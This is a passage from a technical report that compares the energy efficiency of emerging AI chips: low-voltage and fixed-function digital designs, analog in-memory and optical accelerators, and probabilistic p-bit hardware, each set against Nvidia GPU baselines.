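as efficient. The rack's peak points the same way. It performs 608 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second on just under 120 kilowatts, or about 5.1 trillion per joule. The B300 chip alone reaches 3.2 trillion at 8 bits and 10 trillion at 4 bits, a precision that Napier supports only for storing weights. Nor does memory bandwidth explain the gap. Per watt, the Napier rack has about 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100 board.

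Faster links between chips could explain much more. In Tensordyne's example of a model with 2 trillion weights, the chips exchange data 232 times for every token. At 1.5 microseconds each, the exchanges take 0.35 milliseconds per token, which limits one user to about 2,900 tokens per second. At the 10 microseconds that Tensordyne attributes to Nvidia's links, they take 2.3 milliseconds, and the limit is about 430 tokens per second. Chips still draw power while they wait, so a large advantage is plausible for customers who want very fast answers. In a slower service with large batches, GPUs waste less time and the advantage should shrink.

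### Low-voltage arithmetic: Etched

Etched, another start-up, lowers the voltage instead of changing the arithmetic. The company says in *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) that its arithmetic circuits run at less than half the voltage of most AI chips. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage (*CV*²), so halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter. Kleiner Perkins, one of Etched's investors, also estimates a fourfold reduction.

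Transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so each circuit does less work per second. Etched says its chip can still perform several times as many operations per second as other chips in the same area. This is possible if heat, rather than space, limits the other chips. According to Etched, AI chips often slow down to avoid overheating and sustain less than half of their peak speed, while its own chip can run very large mixture-of-experts models at more than 80 percent of its peak.

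The lower voltage applies only to the arithmetic. If arithmetic used half of a system's energy, a fourfold saving there would make the system 1.6 times as efficient. SiliconANGLE (2026) points to a second saving from leaving out training circuits in chips that only run finished models. Tensordyne groups Etched with Taalas because Etched builds some common functions into the circuit, but Etched keeps the weights in ordinary memory, so its chip isn't tied to a single model.

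Half of today's typical 0.7 volts is 0.35 volts, well below the 0.5 volts that some researchers consider the practical minimum. If Etched's claim holds up, chips can get somewhat closer to the physical limits described earlier than those researchers think. Etched has working chips and, according to its *From Zero to One* (2026), shipped its first rack to the trading firm Jane Street in August. Jane Street said it was pleased with early tests, but it also led Etched's latest funding round. Neither announcement gives tokens per joule, a voltage or a benchmark result, so there is much less evidence for the chip's efficiency than for its existence.

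### The chips they have to beat

General AI chips have made system-level gains as large as those the start-ups claim. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* reports Nvidia's figures comparing the GB300 NVL72 with the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. Throughput per megawatt rose up to 15-fold on one large model and, at about 215 tokens per second per user, up to 80-fold on another. Converge Digest reports a gain of up to 50-fold on SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark.

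The chips' own peak operations per joule rose far less, by about 3.5-fold at most from the H100 to the B300. The rest of the gain came from linking 72 GPUs, from software and from serving larger batches at the same response speed. Nvidia's best cases show that a company can achieve a 17-fold gain without a new kind of arithmetic, though such a gain over Blackwell would be remarkable.

Software can improve performance even faster than hardware can. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100-fold improvement within 26 days of the model's release.

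Independent results for the newest chips are still incomplete. SemiAnalysis says in *InferenceX Articles* that Nvidia has promised verifiable figures for Vera Rubin, and the firm expects to add Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI455X. Its earlier InferenceX comparison found that Nvidia's GPUs used much less energy per token than AMD's, but the firm calculated this from the power set aside for each system. OpenAI has reported more work per unit of power from its own inference chip, Jalapeño.

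When Tensordyne ships Napier in 2027, customers will compare it with Vera Rubin. According to Nvidia's figures in the previous section, Vera Rubin produces 5 to 10 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 at matched response speeds. If Tensordyne measured Napier's 17-fold advantage against a GB300, and both companies' claims held for the same task, Napier's advantage over Vera Rubin would be 1.7-fold to 3.4-fold.

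## Analog and optical chips

An analog chip multiplies numbers inside the memory that stores a model's weights. Like Taalas's fixed-model chip, it doesn't fetch the weights, but its owner can still load a new model. Based on figures from a 2026 prototype by IBM and Micron, such a chip serving a single user could use about one fiftieth of the energy per multiplication of a GPU that reads its weights from HBM. The advantage disappears with about 100 simultaneous users, because the GPU can use each read for all of them, while the analog chip must still convert every result to digital form. The largest language model run on such hardware appears to have only 7.1 million weights. Optical chips multiply with light, which takes very little energy, but a leading one performs fewer operations per joule than an H100 because of the electronics around it.

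### Multiplying with currents

Each memory cell in an analog array acts as an adjustable resistor. Its conductance, the current it passes per volt, represents a weight. In resistive memory, voltage pulses change a conducting path through a thin layer of oxide. Phase-change memory switches a material between a crystalline and a glassy state, and flash memory traps charge inside a transistor. All three keep their setting without power. The cells sit where row wires cross column wires, and the array multiplies a matrix by a vector in four steps:

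1. Before the model runs, its owner programs every cell to the conductance that matches its weight.
2. For each input number, a converter applies a matching voltage to one row.
3. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage. The currents in a column flow into the same wire, so they add up.
4. A second kind of converter measures the total current of each column and turns it into a digital number.

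Suppose two cells in a column have conductances of 20 and 50 microsiemens, representing the weights 2 and 5. Their rows carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts, representing the inputs 2 and 1. The currents are 4 and 5 microamperes, and their sum, 9, equals 2 × 2 + 5 × 1. All the columns work at the same time, so an array of 256 × 256 cells performs 65,536 multiplications in one step.

Conductance can't be negative, so many chips represent a weight as the difference between two cells' conductances. If a matrix is too large for one array, designers split it across several, convert each array's partial sums separately and add them digitally, as Karfakis and Gupta (2026) explain in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*.

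The energy a cell dissipates as heat equals conductance × voltage² × time. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study, assumes 50 microsiemens, 0.2 volts and 10 nanoseconds, which gives 20 fJ per multiplication. That is about a twelfth of the 246 fJ that *Exstill* reports for an 8-bit digital multiplication and addition. The saving on memory reads is far larger. One pass through a model with 7 billion weights would take 0.14 millijoules in the cells, while reading the same weights from HBM at 8 bits would take about 375 millijoules. Karfakis and Gupta cite system studies that project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an A100 for models that fit into the arrays.

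### The cost of converting each result

In a 256 × 256 array, 256 multiplications share each output conversion. If a conversion takes 1 pJ, it adds

1,000 fJ / 256 ≈ 4 fJ

to each multiplication, a modest addition to the 20 fJ in the cell. The trouble is that the energy of a conversion rises steeply with precision, and the sums are long numbers. Multiplying an 8-bit input by a 4-bit weight gives up to 12 bits, and adding 256 such products gives up to 8 more. An exact result would therefore need a 20-bit converter.

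Each extra bit halves the smallest difference the converter has to detect. One type of converter counts how often the current fills a small capacitor, and each extra bit makes it count twice as far, using about twice the energy. Where thermal noise is the limit, each extra bit quadruples the energy. The random voltage on a capacitor is √(*kT*/*C*), so halving it takes four times the capacitance, and the energy needed to charge the capacitor is proportional to *C*. The table starts from 1 pJ at 8 bits.

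| Converter precision | Per multiplication, if energy doubles with each bit | Per multiplication, if energy quadruples with each bit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 4 fJ | 4 fJ |
| 10 bits | 16 fJ | 63 fJ |
| 12 bits | 63 fJ | 1,000 fJ |
| 20 bits | 16,000 fJ | 65 million fJ |

At 12 bits, conversion already takes between 3 and 50 times as much energy as the multiplication in the cell. Designers therefore round the sums, typically with 4- to 8-bit converters. Many chips also apply the input one bit at a time to simplify the circuits that drive the rows. If they convert the result after every bit, an 8-bit input needs eight conversions, and the 4 fJ becomes 32 fJ. A larger array would share each conversion among more multiplications, but its sums would have more terms and its wires would lose more voltage.

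Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), of IBM and Micron, measured a complete array with its converters in *3D-NAND-CIM*. They bonded a 14 nm logic chip to a wafer of flash memory. The chip performs 4.2 trillion operations per joule with 8-bit inputs and an error similar to that of 3-bit weights. It uses 0.48 pJ for each pair of one multiplication and one addition, 24 times the 20 fJ estimated for a resistive cell alone. Flash cells differ from resistive ones, but the gap suggests that the converters and control circuits use most of the energy.

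A B300 at its 4-bit peak needs only 0.2 pJ for the same multiplication and addition. However, the GPU also has to fetch the weight, which takes about 27 pJ at the 6.7 pJ per bit given earlier for HBM4. For one user, the analog chip would use 56 times less energy. If *n* users share each read, the two chips are equal when

27 / *n* + 0.2 = 0.48,

or at just under 100 users. A GPU rarely reaches its peak, and the IBM and Micron chip uses an older process, so a commercial analog chip might keep its lead with more users than that. On the other hand, the calculation covers only the multiplication by fixed weights. A language model also has to read each user's stored context, which uses energy on both chips.

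The start-up EnCharge advertises much higher efficiency than IBM and Micron measured. In *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, Peddie (2026) reports that the company's chief executive cites 150 trillion operations per joule for matrix multiplication in published chips that, like EnCharge's, use capacitors instead of resistors. Peddie calculates that EnCharge's EN100 card as a whole reaches about 24 trillion, roughly a sixth of that figure. EnCharge doesn't state whether the EN100's figure is for 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. The card is 7.6 times as efficient as the B300 if it is for 8-bit numbers and 2.4 times as efficient if it is for 4-bit numbers.

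For a language model, the EN100's advantage is probably smaller still. Peddie notes that if the weights stream from the card's ordinary memory, which delivers 68 gigabytes per second, a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights can produce only about 10 tokens per second. At 8.25 watts, the EN100 reads 8.2 gigabytes per joule, compared with 4.8 for an H100, so it would produce at most 1.7 times as many tokens per joule for a single user. The analog arrays save a lot of energy on arithmetic, but the card must still read weights from memory unless the arrays hold the whole model.

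### How much of a model fits

The first four rows below describe analog chips, and the last describes a digital chip that also computes inside its memory. The figures come from a comparison by Narayanan and colleagues and cover the arrays and their converters, not a whole system.

| Chip | Weights stored | Weights per mm² | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash bonded to logic (IBM and Micron, 2026) | 24 million | 4.8 million | 4.2 trillion |
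| Phase-change memory (IBM, two chips, 2023) | 8.5 and 4 million | 66,000 and 28,000 | 20 and 9.8 trillion |
| Resistive memory (2025) | 64,000 | 3,900 | 20.7 trillion |
| Conventional flash (2022) | 76 million | 410,000 | 5.2 trillion |
| Digital, SRAM (2026) | 128,000 | 137,000 | 62.8 trillion |

The digital chip is the most efficient, and it multiplies at 8-bit precision. But its efficiency figure leaves out the energy for reloading its small memory, and a large model would need constant reloading. Capacity is the main reason to use analog memory for a language model, and the IBM and Micron prototype is a large advance in capacity. At its density, a model with 70 billion weights would fill about 17 dies of the largest size a factory can print, compared with about 1,200 at the density of the better phase-change chip.

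The high density comes from stacking cells in at least 48 layers, called tiers, that share one set of converters. Only one tier of an array can work at a time, and each multiplication takes 360 nanoseconds, so a pass through 48 tiers takes about 17 microseconds. Adding tiers therefore raises the number of weights per square millimetre but not the number of operations per second.

Commercial chips store far fewer weights than a large language model needs. Peddie (2026) reports in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* that the start-up TetraMem has sent the factory a design for a chip that stores up to 64 million 4-bit weights. The company is aiming for 50 to 80 trillion operations per joule and plans to use the chip for audio, vision and small language models.

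### Noise, drift and device variation

A digital circuit restores every signal to 0 or 1, but in an analog circuit, errors carry through to the result. Two cells programmed to the same value end up with slightly different conductances, and a cell's current fluctuates from one reading to the next. The conductance also drifts over hours and days. If all the cells drift by the same proportion, the chip can compensate by multiplying its results by a constant, but this doesn't correct the differences between cells.

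Karfakis and Gupta simulated what this does to Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, on resistive memory with 6-bit converters. One day after programming, the model's average benchmark score fell from 74.4 to 27.0 percent. They restored it to 72.2 percent without retraining the model. Their software subtracts the average of each input and handles that part digitally. It also mixes the numbers within an array, much as 4-bit training software does, so that one large value doesn't cause the converter to measure all the others coarsely. The method adds some digital work, but the mixing uses only additions and subtractions.

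The older remedy for errors in analog hardware is to retrain a model with artificial noise until it tolerates them. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) do this in *Analog Foundation Models*, after finding that ordinary language models on analog hardware are less accurate than 4-bit digital ones. The retraining used billions of tokens, and an operator would have to repeat it for each new model.

Analog errors affect some kinds of AI model more than others. *Transcending resistive memory noise constraints for high-precision analogue computing* describes generative models that build their output by solving a differential equation in many steps. Each step starts from the slightly wrong result of the one before, so the errors accumulate.

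The largest language model run on real analog hardware so far appears to be ALBERT, which Mackin and Rasch report in *Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model*. It has 7.1 million distinct weights, which it reuses in each of its 12 layers. The team stored each weight in about four phase-change cells, using 28.3 million cells on a 14 nm IBM chip. On seven tests of language understanding, the average accuracy was 1.8 percent below that of the digital version. Phi-4 has about 2,000 times as many weights, and ALBERT classifies text instead of writing it, so the experiment tests the accuracy of a small model but doesn't show how much energy a chatbot would need.

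Narayanan and colleagues ran a larger network, though not a language model. Their chip held all 11 million weights of an image classifier and correctly classified 95.96 percent of pictures in a test with 10 categories, compared with 96.39 percent in software. With 100 categories, the gap widened from 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. The analog arrays did only the multiplications and ordinary software did everything else, so the chip's efficiency of 4.2 trillion operations per joule doesn't apply to the whole task.

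### Why training is harder than inference

For inference, an operator programs the weights once and reads them millions of times, but training changes the weights after every batch of examples. To change weights, the IBM and Micron chip has to erase a whole block of flash and then program its cells one by one at high voltage. The chip has about 100 million cells for its 24 million weights. Even at one microsecond per cell, which is optimistic for flash, rewriting them all would take 100 seconds, while one pass through the weights takes 17 microseconds. Flash cells also wear out, often after thousands or tens of thousands of rewrites.

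Precision is the other obstacle. A cell with 16 conductance levels can't record a change smaller than the gap between two levels, and most weight changes during training are much smaller than that. Digital systems that train with 4-bit numbers avoid this problem by keeping a second, more precise copy of the weights. An analog chip could do the same, but it would then have to store, read and update a digital copy as well.

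Inference involves some rewriting too. A language model compares each new token with the stored context, whose numbers are computed during the conversation. Karfakis and Gupta leave these calculations to digital circuits. *ROMER* (2026) instead assumes that the context also sits in analog arrays, which would require new writes for every token.

### Peking University's matrix solver

A team at Peking University uses resistive memory for a different operation, solving equations of the form *Ax* = *b* for *x*, where the matrix *A* and the vector *b* are known (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*). Mobile phone base stations solve these equations to separate the signals of different users, and some training methods use them to decide how to change a model's weights.

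An ordinary analog array takes in voltages and produces currents. The solver instead takes in currents that represent *b*, and amplifiers connected in a loop adjust the voltages until the array's own currents balance the input currents. The voltages then represent *x*. The circuit settles in about 120 nanoseconds for a 4 × 4 matrix, but in one test each answer was accurate to only about 2.4 bits.

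Zuo and colleagues make the answer more precise by repeatedly correcting it. To solve 3*x* = 1, suppose the rough circuit multiplies by 0.3 instead of one third. Its first answer is 0.3. Since 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, an error of 0.1 remains. Putting 0.1 through the same circuit gives a correction of 0.03, and the next correction is 0.003, which together bring the answer to 0.333. The same rough circuit can produce every correction, but the error must be calculated exactly. The team does this with arrays that each hold 3 bits of the matrix, then combines the results digitally. Each cycle added about 3 bits of precision, and they inverted a 16 × 16 matrix at 24-bit precision in ten cycles. In a simulated phone network with 128 antennas at the base station, three cycles matched the accuracy of a 32-bit digital processor.

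In their summary, they project that the approach could offer 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of digital processors. Based on the speed and power of their circuits, they project about 10 times the throughput and 3 to 5 times the energy efficiency for a 128 × 128 matrix. The larger figures also assume faster amplifiers and a single array that holds the whole matrix, but the array they built for the rough solution was 8 × 8.

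The baseline for throughput is one core of an H100, which has nearly 17,000 cores. A circuit 1,000 times as fast as one core would have about 6 percent of the whole GPU's speed. The energy comparison doesn't depend on the number of cores and includes the converters, but it covers only equation solving. In the experiment, a personal computer controlled both circuits.

The Chinese company Anatrix has since turned the method into a chip, the AX100, completed in October 2026. It solves an equation in under 100 nanoseconds, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026). Science and Technology Daily's *矩阵方程求解速度快千倍 国产新型模拟计算芯片问世* (2026) reports that it uses about 80 milliwatts, so each solution takes at most about 8 nanojoules. In the company's tests on two models with fewer than 3 million weights each, the resources needed to update the weights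 fell by 92 percent for one model and 56 percent for the other.

Those savings apply only to the update, and the forward and backward passes are no more efficient than before. A training method that doesn't solve matrix equations would not benefit.

### The chip reported as 478 times faster than a GPU

In July 2026 a chip from another Peking University team made headlines, including Chik's *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (2026). The chip reconstructs the folded surface of a brain from medical images; it doesn't run a language model. It gradually deforms a simple shape, and a small neural network determines how each point moves.

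The software has to choose the length of each step in this deformation. Long steps cause errors and short ones take too much time, so an ordinary computer tries a length, checks the error and tries again. The chip does this search using the drift of phase-change memory, a flaw that ruins stored weights in most analog chips. 刁 (2026) explains in *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世* that the conductance of a cell represents the step length, so as the conductance drifts predictably, it runs through the candidate lengths without digital arithmetic. Other cells store the network's weights and multiply by them in the usual way.

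*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), the paper behind the headlines, reports 2.12 milliseconds for one iteration at an error tolerance of 10⁻⁷. A memristor is a resistor that keeps the setting left by earlier currents, such as a phase-change cell. The complete task ran 50 to 478 times as fast as on an A100, but that speedup combines hardware measurements with simulations, and the A100 dates from 2020. The task also suits a GPU poorly because each step has to wait for the one before, which probably leaves most of the GPU's circuits idle.

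The factor of 478 refers to speed, and the paper's summary includes no energy comparison with the GPU. Compared with specialised digital chips, the new chip is 3.8 to 36 times as fast and draws 12 to 25 times less power. If both ranges cover the same tests, each calculation uses at least 45 times less energy (3.8 × 12). According to Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), the analog arrays occupy only 0.28 square millimetres, so the network inside must be tiny compared with a language model.

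### How light multiplies a matrix

Light can form a weighted sum in much the same way as current. The brightness of each beam represents an input, and the fraction of the beam that an optical element lets through represents the weight. When several beams fall on one detector, it produces a current proportional to their total brightness.

Most integrated optical chips use interferometers to set the weights. An interferometer splits a beam into two paths, delays one slightly and recombines them. The waves reinforce where they are in step and cancel where they are out of step. If the delay is a fraction φ/2π of a wavelength, the share of light leaving through one of the two exits is cos²(φ/2). A mesh of interferometers can multiply a set of beams by a matrix in the time the light takes to cross the chip.

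The light itself requires little energy. A photon of the infrared light common in fibre networks carries about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Photons arrive at random, so a count of *n* fluctuates by about √*n*, and distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) takes about 256² ≈ 65,500 photons, or 8 fJ. If 256 multiplications share that output, each uses 0.03 fJ. Even if the laser and the optical path wasted 99 percent of the energy, each multiplication would use about 3 fJ. As with thermal noise, each extra bit of precision quadruples the energy required.

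The components around the light use much more energy. A modulator has to imprint every input on a beam, and every output needs a detector, an amplifier and a converter. At 1 pJ for each input and each output, a 256 × 256 matrix would need about 8 fJ per multiplication, twice the conversion energy of the analog example above. Many chips also set their delays with tiny heaters, which draw power all the time. Because light is hard to store, the chip has to turn the results of each layer back into electrical signals before starting the next.

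Optical components are also large, since they can't be much smaller than the wavelength of the light. The PACE accelerator, which Lightelligence described in *Nature* in 2025, has more than 16,000 optical components for a 64 × 64 matrix, or 4,096 weights. The IBM and Micron flash chip stores over a thousand times as many weights in one square millimetre. An optical chip therefore has to load a language model's weights from ordinary memory piece by piece, which uses the energy that in-memory computing avoids.

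Lightmatter, an American company, described a more complete optical processor in *Nature* the same year. It ran image-recognition and language models with nearly the accuracy of digital hardware, and performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100 and 1.8 trillion for the B300. The comparison is inexact because groups of the optical processor's 16-bit numbers share a scale factor, but optical multiplication has not yet made the whole processor more efficient than these digital chips.

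### UCLA's optical image generator

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, avoid some of these conversions by using light for nearly all the computation, in a single pass. Their system, described in UCLA Samueli's *Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), generates images in three stages. A digital network first turns random numbers into a pattern. Light carrying that pattern then passes through an optical decoder, a surface designed by training it together with the digital network. The emerging light forms the picture, which a camera records.

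The optical system produced images of handwritten digits, clothing, butterflies and faces, as well as pictures in the style of Van Gogh. The Van Gogh pictures were compared with those from a digital diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in 1,000 steps. The optical system needed one pass for each colour of light and produced images of visually comparable quality. UCLA Samueli says the system used a fraction of the energy per image but gives no figure.

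Much of that saving could come from cutting 1,000 steps to one, which digital systems can also do. Developers have trained digital image generators to imitate a slower model in one or a few steps, and the UCLA team likewise used its diffusion model as a teacher. Compared with a one-step digital generator, the optical decoder would save the energy of a single pass through the network, minus the energy used by the laser, the camera and the display that forms the pattern.

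## Chips that compute with noise, oscillators or spikes

Some designers compute with the random fluctuations that spoil an analog chip's results. The American start-up Extropic estimates that its noisy transistor circuits could generate simple images with one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU needs. The estimate is for a simulated chip that generates black-and-white pictures of clothing. With the company's later estimate of the energy per step, the gain is at most about 1,200-fold, and possibly only tenfold against an efficiently used H100 GPU. Unconventional AI projects a 1,000-fold gain from coupled oscillators but had built no chip when it announced this. Spiking chips, which imitate nerve cells, already exist and need very little power, but the best performs only a few times as many operations per joule as an H100.

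### Probabilistic bits and Gibbs sampling

A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a circuit whose output jumps at random between +1 and −1. Its input determines how much of the time it spends at each value. In a network, part of that input comes from other p-bits. Singh, Mohseni-Rajaee and colleagues (2026), in *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion*, give the standard rule. P-bit *i* receives

*I*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ + Σ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ,

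where *h*ᵢ is a fixed bias, *s*ⱼ is the current value of neighbour *j* and *J*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection. It then becomes +1 with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2β*I*ᵢ)). The number β sets how strongly the input counts against the noise.

A network that follows this rule settles into a Boltzmann distribution, which describes how often a system at a fixed temperature occupies each of its possible states. Every combination of values has an energy *E*, and its probability is proportional to *e*^(−β*E*), so lower-energy states are more common. For example, two p-bits with a connection of *J* = 1, no bias and β = 1 have an energy of −1 when they agree and +1 when they differ.

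| State | Energy | *e*^(−*E*) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | −1 | 2.718 | 44% |
| −1, −1 | −1 | 2.718 | 44% |
| +1, −1 | +1 | 0.368 | 6% |
| −1, +1 | +1 | 0.368 | 6% |

The last column is each weight divided by the sum of all four. A network of 1,000 p-bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, so nobody can calculate the sum over all of them. Gibbs sampling avoids the sum by updating one p-bit at a time, given the current values of its neighbours. If the second p-bit is at +1, the first becomes +1 with probability 1 / (1 + *e*⁻²) ≈ 88 percent. Then the second updates in response to the first, and so on. After many updates, the pair spends 44 percent of its time in each of the two agreeing states, as in the table. To train such a network, one adjusts the connections and biases until its most common states resemble the training data.

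Ordinary digital circuits can also supply the noise. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Camsari, June 2026) describes a machine built from FPGAs, digital chips whose circuits users can rewire. It performs more than a trillion p-bit updates per second. Singh and colleagues measured that an FPGA produced about 170 times as many random numbers per joule as an A100, which shows how much a specialised digital circuit can gain without physical noise. They project about 4,400 times as many for tiny magnets that flip at random. They stress that both figures cover only random number generation, not a whole AI task.

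### How Extropic turns noise into an image

An energy-based model of images gives low energy to combinations of pixels that look like real pictures and high energy to everything else. Gibbs sampling changes one pixel at a time, so to get from a picture of a shoe to one of a shirt, it has to pass through many combinations that look like neither.

The two-p-bit network shows how slow this can be. To get from +1, +1 to −1, −1, one p-bit must first disagree with the other. With *J* = 1, that happens in about one update out of 8. With *J* = 5, it happens in about one out of 22,000. A better model of the data has higher barriers between kinds of picture, so the sampler takes longer to mix, which means to visit all of them in the right proportions. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, found that a single large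 model needed several orders of magnitude more energy than the alternative they designed for Extropic, which is a chain of simpler models:

1. Software takes training pictures and flips pixels at random in several stages, until only noise remains.
2. It trains one network of p-bits for each stage to undo the damage done in that stage.
3. To make a new picture, the chip starts from random pixels and passes them to the network for the noisiest stage. A connection ties each pixel of that network's output to the same pixel of its input.
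4. After about 250 rounds of Gibbs sampling, the chip reads out a slightly cleaner picture and passes it to the next network.

Because of the ties in step 3, each network only has to choose among pictures close to its input, and the barriers between those are low. Each network in the main test was a grid of 70 × 70 p-bits, most of them connected to 12 others. Of the 4,900 p-bits, 834 held the data and the rest helped to represent patterns in it. No two p-bits in the same half of the grid are neighbours, so a whole half can update at once, which takes about 100 nanoseconds. A chain of eight networks would therefore need

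8 × 250 × 2 × 100 nanoseconds = 0.4 milliseconds

for a picture.

### The 10,000-fold claim

The task used binarized Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28-pixel pictures of clothes in which every pixel is black or white. Jelinčič and colleagues simulated the p-bits on a GPU because no chip large enough existed. They estimated 1.6 nanojoules for each network in the chain, or 12.8 nanojoules for eight. Dividing the 1.6 nanojoules among 250 rounds and 4,900 p-bits gives 1.3 femtojoules (fJ) per update.

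Only about a quarter of this estimate was measured. On a test chip, the circuit that generates the random bit used 0.35 fJ, roughly what ten of the newest transistors use to switch once. The rest, which covers adding up the neighbours' signals, distributing the clock and driving the wires, comes from physical models. Jelinčič and colleagues write that their calculation "almost certainly underestimates" the energy of a complete device, and that such estimates usually agree with detailed designs to within a factor of ten. In 2026 Extropic used a figure of 13 fJ per sample for its first large chip, ten times the earlier one.

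The GPU's energy estimate can change by just as much. The closest match in quality was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates a picture in one pass. It scored 27.4 on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Extropic's chain scored about 28. The team measured the autoencoder's energy use at 150 microjoules per picture on an A100, while a calculation from the chip's peak 32-bit speed gives 40 microjoules. The H100 performs 29 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the A100 does at 32 bits, which gives the last row of the table.

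| GPU baseline | Energy per picture | Gain at 1.3 fJ per update | Gain at 13 fJ per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, measured | 150 µJ | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| A100, 32-bit peak | 40 µJ | 3,100 | 310 |
| H100, 16-bit peak | 1.4 µJ | 110 | 11 |

A network this small would not keep an H100 fully busy, so the last row underestimates the relative efficiency of Extropic's chip. A gain of 100-fold or more on this task seems plausible if the chip performs as the company now expects. The GPU can also produce better pictures if it uses more energy. A larger autoencoder scored 17.9 using 2.5 millijoules.

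The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of colour photographs with 32 × 32 pixels. P-bits can't represent colours directly, so Jelinčič and colleagues trained a small neural network to turn the p-bits' output into a picture. It had 65,000 weights, while a conventional generator of the same quality needed about 500,000. They estimated the total energy saving at roughly tenfold. More efficient p-bits could hardly increase this saving, because the remaining neural network is still about an eighth the size of the one it replaces. The image quality was also poor, with an FID of about 60, while good conventional generators score in single figures.

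### Transformer-like models and the Z1 chip

Extropic's next chip, Z1, has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 others. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), it updates them more than 50 million times per second and uses less than one watt. These are design figures, and the announcement includes no measurements from a finished Z1. The company has sent the design to the factory and plans early access in 2027. It also plans a cluster of a billion p-bits. The chips in that cluster may need to exchange the values at their edges often, since Camsari's machine matched an undivided GPU simulation only when its chips did this often enough. In July, Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for $75 million, which may pay for production but isn't evidence about efficiency.

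Extropic's *Z1T* (September 2026) adapts the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to this chip. The average output of a p-bit is a smooth function of its weighted inputs, so a p-bit can act as an artificial neuron if the system averages enough samples. As with thermal noise in analog chips and photons in optical ones, each extra bit of precision takes four times as many samples. Extropic's speed estimate assumes 32 samples per layer.

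The model in the energy comparison has four layers and is 512 numbers wide. A conventional network of that shape has 11.55 million weights, but each neuron in this model takes only 4 inputs instead of 512, because Z1's wiring allows no more at this precision. The model's loss on text is about 4.3, compared with 3.4 for GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. On average, it gives the correct next token about 2.5 times less probability than GPT-2 small does (*e*^0.9). The tests left out the rounding of intermediate results that a real Z1 would need. Extropic expects larger versions to catch up with GPT-2 small, but this is an extrapolation.

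Extropic estimates 0.29 microjoules per token, 139 times less than an H100 running at 10 percent utilisation. The p-bits use only 3 percent of that energy, and an FPGA on the same board uses the rest, so making the p-bits more efficient would hardly change the total. The estimate leaves out moving data between the two chips and the last step of the model, which calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. With that step on the FPGA, Extropic's estimate rises to about 136 microjoules per token.

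The H100 must also calculate these scores. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the step takes 2 × 512 × 50,257 ≈ 51 million operations, more than twice as many as the rest of the model. The last column adds the energy for these operations to the H100's total, using the same energy per operation that Extropic uses.

| H100 utilisation | H100 energy without last step | Extropic's gain | Gain with last step included |
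|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.9 µJ | 139 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 8.2 µJ | 28 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 4.1 µJ | 14 | 0.1 |

So for a complete token, Extropic's Z1 system would use between one and ten times as much energy as the H100. If an H100 did the last step for both systems, the Z1 system would use about 1.4 times less energy. Larger models spend a smaller share of their work on the last step, which would help Extropic.

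Extropic's comparison may also overstate the H100's energy use by counting all 512 inputs of each neuron, since a much smaller conventional model might reach the same loss. But it understates the energy per operation. It assumes 0.177 pJ and describes this as the H100's 32-bit figure, when it is actually the chip's 700 watts divided by its peak 8-bit throughput with sparsity. At 16 bits, the H100 uses four times as much.

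Extropic estimates that its Z1 chips would generate 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, compared with about 9,800 that it measured on an H100. Serving one user is an unusually bad case for the GPU, which reached a tiny fraction of one percent of its peak in one such test. Extropic notes that batching would make the GPU far more efficient. The company has not estimated how many Z1 chips the model would need, so operations per dollar are unknown.

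### Noise and continuous numbers

Normal Computing, a New York start-up, uses noise for linear algebra. Suppose a circuit's energy at voltage *x* is ½*ax*² − *bx*. Noise makes the voltage fluctuate, but its average is *b*/*a*, the solution of *ax* = *b*, and its variance (the average squared distance from *b*/*a*) is proportional to 1/*a*. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, the average is 0.5. Many coupled circuits can solve a matrix equation or invert a matrix in the same way. In August 2025 the company announced that it had completed the design of CN101, a chip for linear algebra and random sampling. Its target was up to 1,000 times the energy efficiency of conventional hardware. Solving equations faster does little for a language model, which mostly multiplies matrices, and the same limit applies to Peking University's matrix solver.

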